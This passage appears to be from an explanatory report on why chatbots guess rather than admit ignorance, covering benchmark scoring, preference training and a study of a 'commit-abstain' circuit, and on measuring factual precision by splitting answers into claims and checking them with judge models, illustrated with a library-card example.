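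| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than correct ones from every model. Most users would probably consider that an improvement, but on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, all four models would have scored lower.

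To find out how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave at most partial credit. They took most of the ten from two well-known leaderboards as they stood in June 2025 and chose the others for their influence, so the count describes the tests that got the most attention at the time and can't be generalized to all benchmarks. One of the leaderboards, for example, belongs to a much larger collection that also includes questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer.

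The argument is weakest on whether benchmarks shape training. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout development, when they choose data, designs and algorithms. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know, but they offer no measurements. They show that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same benchmarks, which is good evidence that developers pay attention to them. To measure the effect on training, someone would have to develop two versions of a model in the same way, except that they would choose between candidates for one version by correct answers alone and for the other by a score that also penalises errors.

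Some evidence suggests the pressure from benchmarks is limited. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it answered fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, and some of the latest models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, decline or only partly answer nearly all the obscure questions they don't get right. These developers evidently accepted, or even wanted, more abstentions while the best-known benchmarks still rewarded guesses.

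Test scoring also can't be the only reason a model guesses. In another trial, Kalai and colleagues told the four leading models that an abstention would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. All four still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by declining every question. The models either could not estimate how likely they were to be wrong or did not use that estimate when deciding whether to answer.

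### Answers that people like

Developers also train models on human preferences. In the usual method, people choose between responses to the same question. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer a confident guess to "I don't know", the chatbot will learn to guess.

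Suppose a rater compares two replies to the parent who asked how many e-books her daughter could borrow. One is "Children can borrow five e-books at a time," and the other is "I have no information about e-books, so please ask the library." A rater without the leaflet can't tell that the limit of five is unsupported, and may well choose the first reply because it answers the question.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by the researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar that supports part of this explanation. They found that a more conversational chatbot made people less likely to think that machines lack human intuition and judgement, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that conversational answers seem tailored to the user's question. If raters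 react as these users did, training on their choices could reward an agreeable manner regardless of accuracy.

But that condition is very uncertain. The experiment was about how conversational a chatbot was, not how confident it was, and a chatbot can decline to answer in a warm, conversational way. Trusting an answer is also different from preferring it to another. Developers can also give their raters instructions, reference material and time to check.

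*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment with 419 people, suggests that warnings can also make raters more critical. It compared how people rated genuine text and text containing minor or major hallucinations, with and without a warning about hallucinations. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of both kinds of hallucination but had no significant effect on that of genuine text. Developers who warned their raters might therefore get preferences that penalise invented content more. The participants rated content online rather than choosing training examples, so this too is only indirect evidence.

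Models that grade answers may also favor guessing. In WildBench, judge models score responses to real user chats from 1 to 10. The instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer, though they infer this from the wording and did not test it. They also cite findings that judge models sometimes accept long, wrong answers, even in mathematics. WildBench's judges are not reward models, but a reward model trained to follow a similar rule would teach a chatbot to guess.

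However, there is direct evidence that preference training can reduce some errors. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite research in which it made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A rater can often recognise a well-known misconception but not a wrong date in an obscure person's life. Preference training might therefore remove errors that raters can spot and leave, or even encourage, those they can't. That would reconcile the findings, but the studies described here do not test it.

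GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning does not prove that raters taught it to be overconfident. The chart of this loss covers multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, and it does not show which part of the training caused the change.

### Parts of a model that promote answering or declining

During a model's development, pretraining, benchmarks and preferences may lead it to guess. Researchers can also change parts of a finished model to see which ones make it answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* with ten models from five families, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters.

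Nguyen and colleagues report that earlier researchers traced some hallucinations to circuits that recognise names. A circuit is a group of parts in a model that together produce a behaviour. If a name-recognition circuit misfires, the model might treat a person's name as familiar and give a birthday it never learned. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a more general circuit that would influence whether a model answers or declines any question.

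The researchers began with a measure taken before a model writes its first word, when it has already scored every possible opening. They subtracted the highest score for an opening that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score for any other opening, such as "The answer is", and called the result the commit-abstain margin. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and a negative margin predicts that it will decline. These predictions were correct in 97.6% of cases.

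The researchers used three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. One contains questions with no definite answer, one pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and one has questions that need several documents, one of which may be missing. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one version of Alibaba's Qwen to 41% for one version of Google's Gemma. The margin partly reflected whether a question could be answered, but the models often answered anyway.

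To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of a model's components. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the gates towards open and, separately, towards closed. Most gates moved as pushed. The components whose gates resisted made up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Some promoted answering, and these tended to act earlier in the model's processing than those that promoted abstention. When the model eventually declined to answer, the balance turned sharply towards abstention only in about the last fifth of processing.

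The researchers then changed the strength of these components. The table gives averages for the ten models, with amplification of up to three times:

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify components that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify components that promote abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

This is good evidence that the components affect whether a model answers, because the researchers changed them directly and the behaviour changed in the expected direction. However, a simple adjustment does not solve the problem. Amplifying abstention made the models decline about ten more of every hundred unanswerable questions, but also about ten more of every hundred answerable ones.

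When Nguyen and colleagues made the components that promote answering ten times stronger, the models hardly ever declined an answerable question. Even with the components that promote abstention 1,000 times stronger, the models still answered many unanswerable ones. The researchers conclude that abstention is a late correction, often too weak to reverse an earlier build-up towards answering.

The names of the two groups oversimplify what the circuit does. Removing the components that promote abstention made models answer more often, as expected. They switched from declining to answering in 17.1% of cases and from answering to declining in 7.8%. But removing the components that promote answering also made models answer more often, with corresponding rates of 31.7% and 3.4%, and made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components apparently help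 a model tell the two kinds of question apart as well as promoting answers, so developers could not stop a model from guessing by deleting them.

### Whether models know that they do not know

Nguyen and colleagues describe guessing as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, because the models contain information that a question is unanswerable but do not use it when they respond. As further evidence, they trained a small program to predict from the circuit's activity whether a question was answerable. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. It wrongly classed 12.7% of answerable questions as unanswerable, compared with 32.0% for the margins.

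That information may not mean that the models recognize their own ignorance, since they may partly be responding to how a question is worded. Wagner showed that wording alone is enough to identify many of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, one of the sets on which Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their program worked on new questions. This objection is weaker for questions with a missing document, where the model has to compare the question with the text it received, although those questions may contain clues of their own.

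The researchers also state that they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. The question about Kalai's birthday is answerable, but a model that never learned the date would need to detect a gap in its memory, which may involve different parts of the model than detecting that a question has no answer. The models in the study were also small. The researchers found similar circuits in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but did not test any of the leading chatbots.

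For answerable questions, the test in which models answered twice is more informative. A model that had learned a fact would usually give it both times, while a model that was guessing would often give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthdays. Kalai and colleagues found that abstaining after a disagreement cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions. Most of its wrong answers therefore came with a detectable sign of uncertainty, though detecting it may require a second attempt. The remaining 14% presumably included cases where the model made the same mistake twice.

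These results also help explain why the models in Kalai and colleagues' trial guessed too often even when abstaining was well rewarded. When a model gives a single answer, it may not use all the signs of uncertainty that comparing two answers would reveal. Better incentives in training could teach a model to use those signs, but they would not help with errors that occur without any sign of uncertainty.

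### Whether admitting ignorance costs users

Another explanation is that companies may avoid making their chatbots say "I don't know" because they fear losing users to competitors. This is plausible, since a chatbot that answers every question may seem more capable than one that declines a third of them. But people who offer this explanation usually don't measure how many users a company would lose.

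The experiments on users provide little evidence about whether commercial incentives lead chatbots to answer when they do not know. McVerry describes greater trust in conversational chatbots, which gives companies a reason to make their products personable, but a personable chatbot can still admit ignorance. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, a warning about hallucinations increased "dislikes", which might worry a company, but it had negligible effects on "likes" and "shares" and did not make genuine text seem less accurate. A general warning is also easier to ignore than a chatbot's refusal to answer a user's question.

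A company could test this explanation by giving similar groups of users two versions of a chatbot, one of which declines to answer more often, and comparing how many in each group still use it after several months. The test would have to run long enough for users to discover some of the wrong answers. For example, a parent who is wrongly told that her daughter can borrow five e-books will probably be satisfied with the answer until she learns at the library that it is wrong.

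## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each against the source

A model that answers a question instead of declining it may still have grounds for only part of what it writes. To measure how large that part is, an evaluator splits the answer into claims and checks each one against a source. Suppose that the chatbot in the library example answered the parent in these words:

"Library cards are free for residents. She needs a guardian's signature, and you should bring her birth certificate too. The card is valid for three years, and a replacement costs £2. Children can borrow five e-books at a time."

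The finished check looks like this:

| Claim | Does the leaflet support it? |
|---|---|
| A library card is free for residents | Yes |
| A 12-year-old needs a guardian's signature to get a card | Yes |
| A parent should bring the child's birth certificate when applying | No |
| A card is valid for three years | Yes |
| A replacement card costs £2 | Yes |
| Children can borrow five e-books at a time | No |

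The leaflet supports four of the six claims, or 67%. This share is the answer's *precision*. It can change depending on which source the evaluator chooses, where they cut the sentences, and how closely they require a claim to follow the source.

### Choosing the source

The evaluator can check claims against a full document, a reference answer or the open web.

When the judge model checks claims against the full leaflet, it counts a claim as supported if any line backs it. Finding that line is easy in a leaflet with four facts and harder on a long page. A reference answer is easier to search, but anything its writer left out will count as unsupported. If the writer had omitted the replacement charge because the parent doesn't have a card yet, the judge would mark the chatbot's correct statement of the charge as unsupported, and the chatbot's precision would fall to 50%.

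Checking an answer against a single document can reject true claims that the document omits. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, graded biographies against Wikipedia, then searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support. They found support for three. The sample is small, but it suggests that checking against one good source rejects some true claims, though not very many.

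Checking claims against the web creates other problems. A page about another town's library may seem to support the claim about five e-books, and support for a true claim may be hard to find. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had people check 320 claims from model responses against up to ten Google results each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% unresolved. When the researchers opened the full pages for 15 of the unresolved claims, they could confirm only one. In a web check, "unsupported" therefore often means only that a quick search did not settle the claim.

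A larger source can also lead a judge to see support that isn't there. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model with 9 billion parameters 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The judge got 49 right when it could use only a few dozen passages selected by annotators, but only 14 when it could use all of Wikipedia. Nearly all its errors with Wikipedia were definite verdicts that the claim was true or false. The small collections often contained nothing on the subject, while Wikipedia always had something related. A stronger judge might make fewer of these errors, but the result is a reason not to supply more text than the question needs.

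If a chatbot has been told to use only the leaflet, the leaflet is the obvious source to check its claims against. A reference answer suits questions where the right answer depends on who is asking, if its writer includes everything a good answer might mention. The web is best kept for questions that no single document covers.

### How the method developed

Most current versions of the procedure descend from FActScore. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific statements that people can check. They asked three systems of the time, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-assisted PerplexityAI, for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They then took these steps:

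1. They set aside responses in which the system declined.
2. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and people corrected the list.
3. Other people marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.
4. The researchers divided the number of supported facts by the number of all facts.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI.

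Grading whole sentences would have been quicker but much less precise. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a paper on an open-source version of the method, explains that with small units, graders also don't need the subjective label "partly supported".

Grading by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. Their program retrieved five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asked a model whether each fact was true or false. They report an error rate below 2%, measured as the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole system. The share of wrong verdicts can be higher, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The reported rate also depends on choosing the best of several program variants for each system. ChatGPT was the best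 of the tested judges at deciding individual facts, but when it judged them from retrieved passages, InstructGPT's score was 5.1 points too high and ChatGPT's own was 6.8 points too high, mostly because it accepted unsupported facts.

FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption fails for the library, because an error about the birth certificate could mean a wasted trip for the parent, while an error about the replacement charge would not affect her today. Reasonable disputes occur even in biographies. About 70% of the disagreements between two of the annotators were over cases open to interpretation, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman was "a producer" when he had produced a single music video.

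In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google in a method called SAFE. As Song and colleagues describe it, a model splits the answer into claims using almost the same instructions as FActScore, rewrites each claim to replace vague references, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. It then searches for evidence and judges the remaining claims against the results. FActScore didn't need the rewriting because it compared every fact with one known person's page, but a Google search for "she needs it" would find nothing useful. Wei and colleagues also introduced F1@K, a score that combines precision with a measure of how much information an answer provides.

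Song and colleagues criticized several of these steps. In five texts, the relevance step removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. They also objected that Wei and colleagues applied SAFE to 38 topics but tested its performance only on FActScore's biographies.

VERISCORE extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim has to describe a single event or state, with enough detail about time and place to identify it. The method leaves out advice, opinions and fiction, which FActScore and SAFE would turn into claims that no source could support. The number of claims therefore varies with the kind of text. GPT-4's answers to history questions yielded 1.9 claims per sentence, while its short stories yielded almost none.

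Three raters compared VERISCORE's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VERISCORE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. This somewhat overstates VERISCORE's advantage, because the researchers told the raters to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VERISCORE was designed to produce, and ran SAFE without its relevance step to save time. The evidence that people can check such claims consistently is more straightforward. Three people compared 50 claims with search results, and all three agreed on 82% of them.

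The rule about advice needs care when the questions are practical. "Please ask the library" is advice that needs no source, so an evaluator can leave it out. "You should bring her birth certificate" also sounds like advice, but it implies that the library asks for one. An evaluator who left it out would miss the unsupported statement that the parent is most likely to act on. Evaluators should therefore turn instructions that imply a rule into claims about that rule.

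### Making each claim readable by itself

The judge usually receives each claim without the rest of the answer, so the claim has to make sense alone. For example, "She needs it" should become "A 12-year-old needs a guardian's signature to get a library card." The signature is mentioned earlier in the answer, but the child's age appears only in the parent's question. VERISCORE always gives the splitting model the question, along with up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one sentence after it.

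Rewriting can also change what the answer claims. "Children need a guardian's signature" would be too broad, because the leaflet requires one only for those under 16. The judge might then reject a claim that the chatbot never made. If the splitting model can see the leaflet, it might make the opposite mistake and correct the answer while rewriting it. It is safer to give that model only the question and the answer.

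Small models are not very good at extracting claims. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of extracting them from scientists' reviews of research papers. The best, the small model Qwen3-4B, scored 0.45 out of 1 for putting only one assertion in each claim and 0.52 for making claims readable out of context. Another model, o4-mini, assigned these scores, so they are only a rough guide. Larger models did better in a separate test of how well their claims matched a reference list.

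### How finely to cut

No natural rule determines where one claim ends and the next begins. The sentence "Children can borrow five e-books at a time" can be one claim or three:

| | Coarse split | Fine split |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from the sentence | Children can borrow five e-books at a time | The library lends e-books; children can borrow e-books; the limit for children is five at a time |
| Unsupported claims from the sentence | 1 | 3 |
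| Supported claims in the whole answer | 4 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Precision of the whole answer | 67% | 50% |

The chatbot's answer is the same in both columns. Splitting a supported sentence into more claims can also raise the score. For example, splitting "A card is valid for three years" into "a card expires" and "a card is valid for three years" would raise the precision from 67% to 71%. Finer splitting may therefore raise the score of a model that writes long, detailed sentences the source supports, and it will lower the score of one that adds detail to unsupported claims.

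Song and colleagues give an example of splitting too finely. SAFE turned one statement about Longwood House, where Napoleon lived, into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Each repeats part of the next. Automatic splitting seems to produce claims that are too fine more often than claims that are too coarse. When people corrected the machine-generated facts for Min and colleagues, they merged facts in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%.

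The number of claims can vary widely with the tool used to split the answer. In the comparison by Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, Qwen3-4B produced 923 claims, while a version of Google's Gemma produced 2,464. So precision scores from different tools can't be compared.

Evaluators must also decide how to count claims that depend on an unsupported claim. If the chatbot had added that the e-books return themselves automatically after three weeks, it would have been elaborating on a service the leaflet never mentions. Min and colleagues label such claims irrelevant, along with claims unrelated to the request. Judging by their published figures, irrelevant claims still count in the total and so lower the score. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%, but ChatGPT's only from 58.3% to about 65%. PerplexityAI gains more because it often copied off-topic search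 results.

Splitting an answer can also lose the causes, conditions and exceptions that connect its facts, so these need to be checked as separate claims. Song and colleagues discuss the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A source might support both the victory and the reputation without supporting the link between them. Similarly, a chatbot might say that a child needs a guardian's signature *because the guardian has to pay any fines*. The leaflet supports the signature but gives no reason for it, so if the splitter drops "because", the check will miss the invented reason.

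For most factual answers, a reasonable rule is to split wherever the source could support one part but not another, and nowhere else. Under that rule the e-book sentence remains one claim, because the leaflet doesn't mention any of it. But applying the rule requires knowing the source, which the splitting model ideally doesn't see, so the evaluator has to approximate the rule with examples in the splitting instructions. It matters more that the evaluator uses the same instructions for every model in a comparison and reports the average number of claims per answer alongside the precision.

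### What the judge decides

The judge decides whether the source *entails* the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. The wording doesn't have to match. The leaflet requires a guardian's signature for anyone under 16, so it entails that a 12-year-old needs one, even though it never mentions 12-year-olds. It does not entail that the guardian has to sign at the library, even if that is likely.

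Many evaluators group claims that contradict the source with claims the source doesn't mention, because contradictions are rare. Song and colleagues did this after finding only nine contradictions among 320 claims. Separating the two is useful for a public service, because a wrong charge and an extra detail need different fixes.

Some developers train models specifically to check claims against a source, and others instruct a large general model to do it. Researchers can compare the two approaches on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of claims that people have labelled against source documents. Its test set contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, which cover news summaries, meeting transcripts, long answers to questions and other texts.

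The measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that a judge passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. In RAGTruth, the largest of the 11 datasets, 92% of the claims are supported, so a program that passed every claim would catch no errors and still score 92% on ordinary accuracy, but 50% on balanced accuracy.

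Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report the public ranking as of November 2026. The top five places belong to models that answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, with 27 billion parameters, leads with 79.5%, and a version with only 9 billion parameters scores 77.8%. The researchers also tested two such models and a leading general model on the same sample of 2,992 claims, together with their own system, which combines the verdicts of all three:

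| Judge | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Specialised model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The researchers founded the company that sells the combined system, and they do not name the three models. They also gave the general model only one version of the instructions, and another might have changed its results. Differences of about a point on this test mean little. Still, the table contains no evidence that an evaluator has to pay for a large general model to get accurate verdicts.

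The models differ much more in their balance between the two kinds of error than in their accuracy. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's claims are supported. With the error rates in the table, specialised model A would mark 84% as supported and the general model 74%. An evaluator who switched from model A to the general model would see the chatbot's score drop by ten points even though the chatbot had not changed.

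A judge's accuracy also varies widely with the type of text. The leading judges score about 90% on REVEAL, which tests steps of reasoning, but only about 60% on ExpertQA, where claims come from answers to specialists' questions. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's average on LLM-AggreFact will hold for library leaflets.

The results support splitting long passages before judging them. In one dataset of news summaries, a single reading by model A caught 21 of 57 summaries with errors, and the combined system caught 33. Reading the summary one sentence at a time helped in eight of the 15 cases that the combined system got right and model A got wrong. But the combined system did worse than model A on claims from Wikipedia, where it accepted only 71% of the supported claims. In a sample of its errors there, it mostly rejected fair paraphrases or rejected claims because a trivial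 detail was missing.

### Judges that are too strict

Over-strictness was also the main problem in *Peerify*. As one of their tests, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues took 500 claims directly from research papers, so that the papers supported every one. They then had five models check each claim against passages retrieved from the paper, and inspected 150 of the errors, 30 from each model:

| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
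|---|---|---|
| The model had the right passage but demanded an exact detail | 83 | 55.3% |
| The search did not retrieve the right passage | 54 | 36.0% |
| The output was malformed | 13 | 8.7% |

The missing details were things like an exact count or a pointer to an appendix. In the library example, a judge might reject "the card lasts three years" because the leaflet's wording, "valid for three years", omits when the period begins.

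These figures show that a judge's rejections deserve checking, because many of them may concern details too minor to matter to readers. Whether judges are generally too strict remains unclear, because every claim in the test was supported and a judge could err only in that direction. Even a label of "partially supported" counted as an error.

When the source is short, a simpler way to avoid retrieval errors is to give the judge the whole text. For long documents, it is less clear whether this works better than retrieving passages. OpenAI's o4-mini judged 86.6% of the same claims correctly with the full paper and 90.4% with the best retrieval method, although the two figures may not cover quite the same papers.

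### Judges that are too lenient

Judges most easily miss unsupported claims that are worded like the source but are stronger. The leaflet offers free cards to residents. If the chatbot wrote "cards are free for everyone", nearly every word would match the leaflet, and a lenient judge might mark the claim as supported.

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three judge models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, largely because it more readily classed claims as overstated, meaning they exaggerated the source's certainty or scope.

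Human annotators did not settle which judge was right. One annotator labelled 102 of the claims. Grok 4.1 Fast had accepted 14 claims that this annotator considered unsupported and rejected six that the annotator accepted, so it was clearly lenient. GPT-5.2 had rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently in borderline cases of overstatement. A second annotator labelled 101 other claims and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 94% of them. Whether a claim that slightly overstates its source counts as supported depends partly on how "supported" is defined, and an evaluator who doesn't define it leaves the decision to the judge.

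For a public service, the stricter definition seems better when the stronger wording would change what someone does. A parent from the next town who reads "Cards are free for everyone" could make a wasted trip to the library, whereas "Cards are completely free for residents" adds emphasis without misleading anyone.

### Different verdicts on the same evidence

In the audit of video citations, all three judges received the same text and instructions, so neither the text nor the instructions could explain the difference. Pavlíček and colleagues compared more judges in this way, giving ten models with between 9 and 122 billion parameters identical passages for 293 claims. The correct label for 215 of these claims was "supported" or "refuted", but between 17 (8%) and 82 (38%) of them ended up as "not enough information", depending on the judge. Larger models were not reliably better. The model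 with 9 billion parameters had the fewest such verdicts, while a related model with 122 billion had 28.

Some of the 476 cases came from a program that overrode verdicts when a judge's reply lacked the expected evidence, but 391 came from the judges themselves. The judges also tended to have trouble with the same claims. None had trouble with 76 of the claims, while at least seven had trouble with 26. The researchers did not check whether the passages for those claims were sufficient, so a few of these verdicts may have been justified.

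When they examined one judge more closely, on claims for which it had the full evidence, they found that it often failed to take a small step of reasoning, such as dividing two stated numbers to check a percentage. A judge like this might accept that under-16s need a signature and still reject the claim about a 12-year-old.

Eight of the ten judges also sometimes gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning. In one case, the judge had the right passage and correctly reasoned that it refuted the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but entered "supported" as its verdict. An evaluator can catch some of these contradictions by asking for the supporting passage along with the verdict and flagging replies in which the two disagree.

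Even a single judge may give different verdicts on the same request. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same 293 requests twice with settings that should have given identical results, and 20 verdicts changed. The changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by only one claim in each of the three datasets. Averages over many claims are therefore fairly stable, but the verdict on any one answer may depend partly on chance.

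A system with several judges depends less on any one of them, but its designers must still choose how strict to make it. Hobbs and Hinson's system rejects a claim as contradicted only if two of its three models agree. It passes more supported claims than the general model alone, but catches fewer unsupported ones.

### Correcting the supported share for judge error

An evaluator who knows how often a judge accepts unsupported claims and rejects supported ones can use the same correction as for abstention detectors to estimate the share of claims that are actually supported.

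Call the share of supported claims that the judge passes its *pass rate*, and the share of unsupported claims that it catches its *catch rate*. The judge passes most of the supported claims and, wrongly, some of the unsupported ones:

reported share = pass rate × true share + (1 − catch rate) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share + catch rate − 1) ÷ (pass rate + catch rate − 1)

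Suppose that a judge reports 92% of claims as supported, passes 98% of supported claims and catches 60% of unsupported ones. The true share is (0.92 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.52 ÷ 0.58, which is about 90%. For 10,000 claims, the numbers are:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really supported | 8,786 | 179 | 8,965 |
| Really unsupported | 414 | 621 | 1,035 |
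| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The correction lowers the supported share by only two points, but it raises the share of unsupported claims, which the evaluator probably cares about most, from 8% to more than 10%. The judge missed 414 of the 1,035 unsupported claims, and 179 of the 800 claims it rejected were supported.

Evaluators have to measure the two rates on their own material. With the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured for specialised model A, 89.5% and 67.8%, the formula would turn a reported 92% into 104%. A result above 100% or below zero is a sign that the rates don't fit the claims. Rates taken from another study can also give a wrong result that is believable enough to go unnoticed.

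The formula becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If the pass rate and catch rate add up to little more than 100%, the divisor is close to zero, and a small error in either rate produces a large error in the result. A judge whose rates add up to exactly 100% passes supported and unsupported claims equally often, so no calculation can recover the true share of supported claims from its verdicts.

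As with abstention detectors, each chatbot needs its own correction. In the test by Min and colleagues, the ChatGPT judge inflated the scores of InstructGPT and ChatGPT by five points or more, but PerplexityAI's score by less than one point. The correction also applies only to totals. We can use it to estimate that the judge accepted 414 unsupported claims, but not to identify those claims, so it can't correct the score of any single answer.

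### Checking by hand

People need to read some of the claims to measure the judge's errors and find mistakes in the splitting. They don't have to read many, but it matters which ones they read.

1. **Check the splitting first.** Take about 50 answers, spread over all the chatbots in the comparison, and read each one beside its list of claims. Count the statements that the list omits, the claims that the answer never made, and the claims that need cutting or merging. The judge can't correct any of these, because it never compares the list with the answer.
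2. **Write down the difficult rules.** Decide how to treat strengthened wording, missing details, small steps of reasoning, and advice that implies a rule. Give the people and the judge the same rules.
3. **Draw claims from both of the judge's piles.** Take some that it passed and some that it rejected, from as many different answers as possible, since errors within one answer tend to go together. Mix them and hide the judge's verdicts.
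4. **Have two people label some of the same claims.** If they often disagree, the rules are unclear, and the judge's apparent errors may not be errors. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's annotators first labelled 49 claims in common and agreed on 88% before continuing separately.
5. **Calculate the true share from the two piles.** Multiply the share of claims that the judge passed by the proportion of them that people also accept. Then add the share that it rejected multiplied by the proportion of those that people accept.

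In the example, people would accept 95.5% of the claims that the judge passed and 22.4% of those it rejected. The true share is 0.92 × 0.955 + 0.08 × 0.224, or about 90%, as before. This calculation doesn't require the pass rate or the catch rate. To report those too, the evaluator has to scale each group up to its real size. If the sample contains equal numbers of passed and rejected claims, as it often does, the raw counts will overstate the catch rate.

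Uncertainty about the passed claims affects the result more than uncertainty about the rejected ones, because far more claims pass. Most of the reading should therefore go to the passed claims, even though the interesting errors seem to be among the rejected ones. If people read 100 passed claims and find five unsupported, the true proportion could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, which leaves the supported share uncertain by about eight points. If they read 100 rejected claims and find 22 supported, the plausible range is 15% to 31%, but this adds little more than one point of uncertainty because so few claims are rejected. Reading 400 passed claims and 100 rejected ones would narrow the uncertainty about the passed claims to about four points.

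A library should not choose between two chatbots based on a difference smaller than this uncertainty. The evaluator should also repeat the check after any change to the judge model, its instructions or the splitting tool. A judge used through an online service may change even if the evaluator changes nothing, because companies update and withdraw their models. Keeping the hand-labelled claims reduces the work of repeating the check, because the new judge can grade the same claims and people need to read only enough new ones to confirm that the chatbots' answers are still of the same kind.

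## Measuring what the model adds beyond the source

Suppose the parent from the library example asks only how to get a card for her daughter. The chatbot gives all four facts from the leaflet, then tells her to bring the girl's birth certificate. A judge model that gives one verdict per answer will probably mark this one as correct because it contains everything in the reference answer, even though the chatbot had no grounds for the instruction about the birth certificate.

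Splitting the answer into five claims reveals the problem, because the leaflet supports only four of them. But precision would still be 80% if the fifth claim were an invented e-book limit or an exaggeration of something in the leaflet. An instruction that prevents one of these errors may not prevent another, so evaluators have reason to count them separately.

### Gaps, extras and exaggerations

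A model *fills a gap* when it answers a part of the question that the source does not cover, as the chatbot did with the e-books. It *adds to a covered part* when it answers from the source but also includes something the source does not contain, such as the birth certificate. It *strengthens* the source when it turns a qualified statement into a firmer or broader one. Suppose a university states that most programmes require an English test score of 6.5, and a chatbot replies that the required score is 6.5. That reply would mislead an applicant to a programme that requires 7.

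In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's audit of video citations, contradictions made up only 4% to 19% of the claims that judge models rejected, depending on the judge and the subject. GPT-5.2 classed 60% to 66% of its rejected claims as overstated, while the other two judges classed most of theirs as specific details missing from the video.

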